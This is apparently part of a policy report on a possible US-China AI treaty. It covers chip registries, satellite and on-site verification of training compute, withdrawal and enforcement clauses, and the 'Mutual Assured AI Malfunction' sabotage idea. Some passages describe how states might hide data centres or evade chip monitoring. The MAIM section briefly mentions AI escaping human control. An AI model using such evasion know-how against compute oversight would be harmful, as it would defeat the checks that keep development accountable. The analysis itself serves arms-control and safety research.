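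The leaders' meeting produced two spoken commitments. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not describe them or give a date (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the official exchange was to follow on 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether the officials met that day or agreed on anything.

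### What each side would have to give up

Trump explained his rejection of deeper cooperation to reporters after Xi's September visit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," The Irish Times quotes him as saying. Bessent adds that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If China signed a cap and secretly broke it, the United States could lose that lead and find out too late. To accept inspections or a cap, Washington would have to open its companies' data centres to foreigners and trust that it would catch cheating in time. Notifying China of incidents would carry much less risk, mainly some embarrassment.

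China supports a larger UN role in AI governance. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry calls the UN the "main channel" for that work, and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has asked for a global framework based on consensus. Any large state can block a limit it dislikes under a consensus rule, so this position commits Beijing to little until a draft exists. An effective treaty would require China to admit inspectors, and probably to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. A cap would also keep China behind the United States unless Washington gave something in return, such as access to chips.

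The middle powers would give up less at home, since few of them have a frontier developer. But mandatory tests could delay their access to new models, and those with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have to let inspectors in. India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. MIRI's cap would freeze that gap unless members shared the benefits of existing models, so a treaty that needs India's support would have to include terms on access.

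Campaigners for a ban think these smaller agreements waste time. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require licences before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. He says a ban is practicable for now because a handful of companies dominate advanced chipmaking, but he expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to change that within years. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause and a ban.

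Miotti's point about timing is a good reason to start counting chips soon, but it doesn't show that governments would agree to a ban soon. Campaigners may have to accept a weaker first treaty that lets companies keep building more capable models. They would also have to openly defend a ban's drawbacks, including slower medical research and restrictions on what scientists may study. Miotti says no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower every government, but many officials who would agree still believe their own country could keep control.

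### What Washington and Beijing could sign now

Incident notification has the best chance of being agreed. The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms, and neither would have to reveal how its models work or slow its companies down. They still have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name the officials on each side who will respond, which a text of one or two pages could do.

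A narrow clause on nuclear weapons also looks achievable. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use them, and both governments published that commitment. The understanding from Shenzhen is broader but weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi that AI must remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. For example, an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation has little control over the decision. Such a clause would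 not affect how companies develop models.

An exchange of testing methods is plausible too, though the evidence comes mostly from Bessent. China has said it wants the dialogue to continue but has not publicly accepted a list of tests. A duty to run the tests would be harder for Trump to accept, since he said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might accept the same duty if it came from an agreement with Xi alone and he could call it a joint guardrail.

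Inspections and caps are out of reach for now. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A serious accident could quickly change that judgment, which is a reason to have a draft ready.

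Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could sign a notification clause. The clause should be separate from any trade agreement. Bessent and He run both sets of talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, each government might be tempted to stop answering the other's calls about AI as well.

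## Verifying that states and companies comply with a treaty

The United States and China could notify each other of AI incidents without much checking, but neither would accept a cap on training unless it could tell whether the other was keeping to it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

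Sacks is right about one part of verification, checking what data centres compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on such computation, but they thought five years of serious effort could change that. Other parts of verification, such as counting chips and inspecting buildings, need no new technology.

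### Why the checks start with chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. They can copy data and algorithms in seconds, and an inspector cannot count the copies. Chips, which provide the computing power, are physical objects with serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories.

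Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and need big cooling systems. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its top speed, so the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

With 100,000 chips, the run would last 29 days and draw about 100 megawatts (MW). It would last more than nine months with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000. A developer who wants to keep up with rivals therefore needs a very large site.

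A lower cap on training compute is harder to police. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ would take 100,000 chips most of a year, while exceeding MIRI's would take 1,000 chips 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like any other commercial building.

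### Following a chip from the factory to the training run

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Satellites need almost none, inspectors need the country's permission, and some methods need special rules for the hardware itself. A full system would combine these methods.

Each member would begin by listing its AI chips and the data centres that house them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such lists to the itemised inventories of nuclear material that the IAEA collects. It rates their feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them. Two governments could still exchange lists directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles.

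The other members would need some idea of what a list leaves out. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the 29-day run needs. Fewer chips will be missing from a registry if governments start it sooner.

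Members would also track new chips as companies sell them. American export controls show how hard this is. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the company, which alleges that dummy servers replaced missing ones during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. A treaty would make tracking easier in one respect, because China would have agreed to the count.

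Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals little about chips still in a warehouse.

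Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the list. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 1% of the chips on the list were missing, a random sample of 300 from the list would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), even at a site with 100,000 chips.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. As Ansari explains, the chips would regularly save a "hash" of the partly trained model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors would collect these codes from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training. They could also rerun short stretches of the training to see whether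 they got the same result.

A site's declarations must also account for all the time its chips had available. A site with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in 30 days, and an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave nearly all of them unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips actually did.

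Employees may know about a violation long before an inspector does. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, though the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A treaty would have to protect staff from their own government, perhaps by offering them asylum. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the permission of the state they are watching, but a government that relies on a secret source may be unable to show its evidence to the other treaty members.

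### Finding sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. Seven of the eight proposals they compared included inspections of known sites, but two had no method for finding unknown ones.

Satellites can usually pick out a data centre that draws more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised all the data centres above 10 MW in the sample and none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

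The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Smaller sites are also far more numerous. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An agency could visit every site above 10 MW each year, but it could hardly do so for every site above 0.1 MW.

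### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

As algorithms improve, smaller sites can train dangerous models. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train a dangerous model today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That rate is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The table shows what a 29-day run would need.

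| Time from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 33 MW |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 3.7 MW |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |

If a treaty fixed its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would fall below it after about 25 months (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years). At about the same time, the site would become too small for satellites to recognise. Ho and colleagues gave a range of five to 14 months for each halving of the compute needed, so the run could fall below the threshold after anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

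To keep up with a threefold gain, the members would have to divide the threshold by three every year and set it low enough to last until the next revision. If they revise it every *t* years, it should start at the dangerous amount divided by 3^*t*. With annual revisions, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a revision every five years, the interval between the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, it is about 4 × 10²³ (10²⁶ ÷ 243), slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless the members voted to stop it, so that a deadlock would not weaken the limit.

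Each time the compute threshold was lowered, it would cover more harmless work. Ansari cites research which found that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many academic and business uses. Other researchers want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, because leading models use more compute every year. These positions are compatible because the EU's threshold picks out the largest models of the day and should rise as they grow, while a cap that keeps a particular ability out of reach has to fall.

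### How ready the methods are

Researchers broadly agree on which methods are available now, but less on how long the others will take.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Available now | Takes many staff and can't watch a site continuously |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Nobody knows how well they would work |
| Satellites | Available now for sites above about 10 MW | Miss small or well-hidden sites |
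| Timing a chip's answers to locate it | About a year | Shows little before installation |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps months to build the first ones | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| New monitoring features inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Buyers must trust the manufacturer |

New features inside the chip would therefore take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty most needs, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are the least mature.

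Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they rely mainly on security features that some chips already have and on separate devices in the data centre's network. They think developers could design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Their optimism is fairly robust because they assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly, both of which would make verification harder. But the five years begin only once governments make a serious effort. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

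Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect a determined state could get round the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their working paper had not been formally peer-reviewed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The records would give inspectors raw evidence for later checks, but would not help them find undeclared chips.

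Governments that don't want to wait for better verification technology can accept more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This makes an early treaty technically possible but politically harder, since members would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites that better devices might one day monitor remotely.

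### What chip checks see poorly

Inspectors who watch every large data centre will still miss some important work. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. If they can, watching large sites will become much less useful.

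Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and many models give better answers when given more computing time per question. A treaty that only limits large training runs would not cover either kind of improvement, so it would also need to require tests of the models.

Research on algorithms barely shows up in chip records, because testing a new idea may take only a few small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests two checks on monitored clusters. Software could examine training code for new methods and scan people's conversations with AI models for signs of banned research. Neither check would work on unmonitored chips. Scanning conversations would also give governments a powerful way to spy on scientists and everyone else, and would be hard to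 justify unless the danger were extreme and no milder limit could work.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical inspections | Proposed AI checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals and the plants that handle them | Chips and the work they do |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | Depends on the chemical; each state may keep one tonne of the most dangerous ones for permitted purposes | A compute total that falls as algorithms improve |
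| How often | A yearly evaluation of each state, with checks as often as monthly for the most sensitive material | At most two routine visits a year to an ordinary industrial plant | Continuous records, with visits to confirm them |
| Who must accept inspections | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | All members | Undecided |

The IAEA's basic method for tracking nuclear material would also work well for AI chips. Its inspectors take the amount a plant had at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material, since a plant can lose small amounts of powder or liquid in its pipes.

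The agency also compares what states declare with news reports, scientific papers and company announcements, which it collects in a database that updates twice a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database like this for AI, because they wouldn't need any government's consent.

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two thirds each year. Few buildings contain plutonium, but thousands of businesses have good reasons to own AI chips, so an inspector can't treat owning them as a warning sign. Monthly visits would also be too infrequent on their own, because a developer with 100,000 chips could complete the training run between visits. An inventory check wouldn't reveal that someone had stolen a model by copying it, because the original would still be there.

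The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in some ways. Its inspectors deal with an industry that uses dangerous chemicals to make ordinary products, and its rules are the same for all members, including the United States and China. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A request implies an accusation, which can damage relations and embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty should therefore require some short-notice inspections at randomly chosen sites, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

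### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Governments have worried for decades that inspectors might be spies. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, rather than an expert's calculation. In the end, the two governments left underground tests out of the treaty.

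Inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty could see things worth stealing, such as the weights of an unreleased model, the code that trained it, and military or customer data. The War on the Rocks article argues that better software for analysing inspection records would find more violations but would also extract more secrets from the same records.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Equipment at the developer's site would record hashes of the developer's code and data. The developer would then encrypt the code and data and send them to the centre. Software there would confirm that they matched the hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the building. Chemical inspectors already do something similar on a small scale, using instruments they can set to report only the chemicals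 on the convention's lists.

Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. Nobody can check the entire structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues prefer simple monitoring devices made in older types of factory, where both sides could take part in production. The neutral centre would also hold copies of the industry's most valuable secrets, which would make it an obvious target for hackers.

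Monitoring chips would be more acceptable if they couldn't also be disabled remotely. Some designs would let an authority shut down a chip when its owner broke the rules. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, since it would give the United States and a few other producers power over the importers' computers. A treaty could leave out remote shutdown, and the chips could still provide most of the information needed to check compliance.

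A less ambitious treaty would need less access. The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Neither would have to fall behind to comply, so each might accept more doubt about the other's compliance than it would under a cap. The agreement would appeal less to a government that expected a short lead to give it a lasting advantage, because declaring a run in advance would give its rival time to respond.

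Chinese and Western researchers are already working on these questions together. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, called for more research and testing of methods that both countries could trust. As a good first test, each country could open one commercial data centre, well away from any military work, to a few inspectors from the other. The inspectors could count its chips, try out monitoring devices and report what they could not check. Neither country would have to limit its AI development, and both would find out how far Sacks is right.

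## Making a treaty enter into force, survive withdrawal and answer violations

Even if inspectors could tell whether Washington and Beijing were keeping to a cap on training, a treaty would still need rules on when the cap starts, how it changes, who can leave and what happens to a member that cheats. Negotiators put these rules in the closing clauses. Strict clauses make a treaty harder to escape, but they also discourage governments from joining. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that an easy exit persuades more states to ratify but gives members less reason to rely on each other.

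### How many states must ratify

A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Malta and Fiji could therefore bring it into force by themselves, and it would then bind no country that has a frontier developer.

At the other extreme, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. It has never entered into force because some of those states have not ratified it. By November 2026, 179 states had ratified, according to Kommersant, but only 35 of the necessary 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan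 and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The condition gives each of the 44 states a veto, and the treaty has no way around it. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains that if the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could call a conference to speed up its entry into force. But the conference can't waive the condition.

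The test ban has still done some good. States have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, though the nuclear powers also had other reasons to stop. More than 90% of the treaty's 337 monitoring sites are ready, and they already share their data. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. In November, about 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia, the head of the treaty's preparatory commission told Kommersant.

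The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used a better condition. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from states that together consumed at least two thirds of the chemicals it limited. An AI treaty could count computing power in the same way. But the United States hosts most of the world's AI chips, so it could block the treaty under almost any such rule, while the other members might reach the required share without China. A treaty capping training would therefore have to name both countries as states that must ratify before it takes effect.

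### Starting before ratification

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally end this provisional application by announcing that it doesn't intend to join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade from 1948 until the 1990s, although its members only ever applied it provisionally.

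A treaty's duties are legally binding while it is applied provisionally. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has suggested that if the United States and China ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, it could be applied provisionally, including its inspections.

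Provisional application would suit the lighter duties in an AI treaty. An American president could probably report AI incidents to China, or exchange lists of chips that the government already holds, without waiting for the Senate. But the president would normally need a statute to stop a company from training a model, and senators would object to an attempt to bypass their vote on a cap.

### Tightening a limit without new ratifications

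In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to eliminate those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. They made these changes through the protocol's adjustment procedure, so no parliament had to ratify the new dates.

The two-thirds vote for an adjustment must include a majority of the developing members and a majority of the others, and the new limit takes effect six months after the official notice. The members have always reached consensus instead of voting, but a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted. Limiting a new group of chemicals in 2016 required an amendment, which the United States didn't ratify until 2022.

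An AI treaty could make the same distinction. Members could adjust the compute threshold and the list of required tests by vote, while a new kind of duty, such as a limit on research, would need ratification. But six months would be too long to wait for an adjustment. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls by 42% in six months (1 − 1/√3) but by only 9% in one month.

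National law has to follow the adjustments. In 2006 an American appeals court held that it could not enforce the protocol members' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide, because those decisions were not American law. Congress had avoided this problem for the main limits by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule whenever the protocol's schedule was sped up. A statute on frontier AI could tie its threshold to the treaty's in the same way.

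### What a notice period gives the other members

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain its reasons, but as Helfer points out, it alone judges whether they are good enough. The notice period is therefore the real constraint on leaving. The last column of the table shows how much the time horizon of AI models would grow during each notice period if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

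| Treaty | Notice period | What happened | Growth in AI's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 | 100-fold |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 | 1.8-fold |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 | 3.2-fold |
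| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Six months | The United States left in August 2019 | 3.2-fold |
| New START (2010) | Three months | It expired in February 2026 | 1.8-fold |

At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, six months would bring 1.8-fold growth. Both figures describe development without a cap. An effective cap would slow the members' own models, so the figures are a better guide to what a country outside the treaty could achieve.

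A notice period gives the other members time to respond to a withdrawal. Battleships took years to build, so Japan's rivals could start building their own before Japan had finished many new ones. Members of an AI treaty would have much less time. A country that was leaving could buy chips and build data centres during the notice period, then train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days on 100,000 chips. The United States acted similarly fast when it left the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after leaving.

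North Korea found a gap in the notice rule. It gave notice in March 1993, when inspectors were asking about its plutonium, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to wait only the one remaining day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A sentence in the treaty saying that a suspended notice lapses would have closed this gap.

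Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI compute require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the treaty that gets enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members bound while the outsider caught up. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

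His argument is good when the danger comes from outside, but weaker if the United States or China wants to leave for its own advantage, because the other members would then want as much warning as possible. The treaty could set a longer notice period for ordinary withdrawals and a much shorter one if inspectors confirm that an outsider has exceeded the limit.

### Treaties that simply expire

Neither the United States nor Russia withdrew from New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in early 2021, days before it would have lapsed. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

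Finke nevertheless wants an AI agreement to expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed term would reassure governments that they were not giving up advanced AI forever. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could prepare for its last day, and New START shows that relations may be too poor to negotiate a successor when one is needed. Limits that continued until the members agreed to end them would be safer, though fewer governments would accept them.

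### How often states leave

Among multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, Helfer counted 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications from 1945 to 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

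These figures leave out treaties between two parties, which Helfer says states leave far more often. That excludes the ABM and INF treaties, and it would exclude a treaty between the United States and China. He also left out threats to leave and notices that a state took back before they took effect, such as North Korea's in 1993. But some of the exits he counted were harmless, because the state was replacing an old treaty with a newer version. The average treaty is also a poor guide to how long states would keep to a limit on a technology that both main members consider vital to their power.

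The political scientist Averell Schmidt found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer later treaties with it. This could deter a middle power that depends on many agreements from withdrawing. It would probably matter less to the United States or China if either believed that leaving would give it a decisive lead in AI.

### When a member cheats

A state that can violate a treaty in secret has no need to withdraw from it. According to Finke, no state has ever left the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections. By then the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention let other members complain to the UN Security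 Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

Treaties with inspections have done better, though they also need a way to respond to cheating. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023. But Syria kept some of its chemical weapons after it joined in 2013 and used them again. The other members didn't suspend its voting rights until 2021.

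The Montreal Protocol added a commercial penalty for staying out by banning its members from trading the listed chemicals with nonmembers. Countries that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol.

If a treaty sets no penalty for a serious breach, the other members' usual remedy is to suspend or end the treaty. For a cap on training, this would be close to the worst outcome, because everyone would start racing again. An AI treaty therefore needs penalties that leave the cap in place.

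### Evidence on enforcement

The broadest evidence on what makes treaties work comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Of these, 82 reported enough detail to be combined statistically, giving 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

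Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Hoffman and his colleagues found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises or maritime issues. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help in these fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier described enforcement as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority could impose. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members.

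The results weakly support a small AI treaty with penalties. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case the penalties don't explain the better outcomes. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that there was none, especially for security treaties, which researchers can't test in an experiment. Like Helfer's count, the study excluded treaties between two countries.

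AI also differs from human rights, where a government that breaks a treaty mostly harms its own citizens and other members lose little by ignoring the violation. If either China or the United States secretly exceeded a cap on training, the other would have a strong reason to respond. Inspections might achieve more in an AI treaty than oversight did in the treaties Hoffman and his colleagues studied, because a member that learned of a violation would want to act on it.

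### Chip supply, sanctions and automatic penalties

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses access to chips as an incentive to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If members also refused to supply a country that broke the rules, that country would soon struggle to replace or expand its data centres. But its existing chips would keep working, perhaps for long enough to finish a dangerous model. The penalty would work best against countries that import their chips, and less well against China, which is building its own chip industry. It would also be hard to use against the United States, because the Netherlands and Taiwan would need a lot of courage to cut it off.

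Economic sanctions could go further, but the United States and China can each veto them in the Security Council. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around this problem. If a member reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even a penalty that a veto can't block depends on states being willing to apply it.

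An AI treaty could make the supply cut automatic in the same way. Once inspectors reported a breach, the other members would have to stop their exports to the accused member unless a large majority voted against doing so. This would spare each government from accusing a powerful trading partner. It would also give the inspectors a lot of power, so the accused member would need a few days to correct a mistake or appeal.

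### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher deterrent than export bans, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that could escape human control, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each country would expect this, so none would race ahead. They compare this with nuclear deterrence and deny that they are advocating attacks. In their view, states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's projects, and the task is to keep that situation stable.

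MAIM has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a court, a vote or the violator's consent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and could lead to war. It adds that if countries protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

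This last objection is especially serious because the measures that keep thieves from stealing a model's weights also make the model harder to sabotage. Deterrence could also make verification harder, since a government that feared an attack on its data centres would be reluctant to tell foreign inspectors where they were.

A treaty could make deterrence less dangerous by defining the limit clearly, so that a government wouldn't mistake permitted work for a bid for dominance. But it shouldn't authorise sabotage. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues ask members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement. Listing those measures would be better, because one government might interpret the phrase as export controls and another as air strikes.

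### A model set of closing clauses

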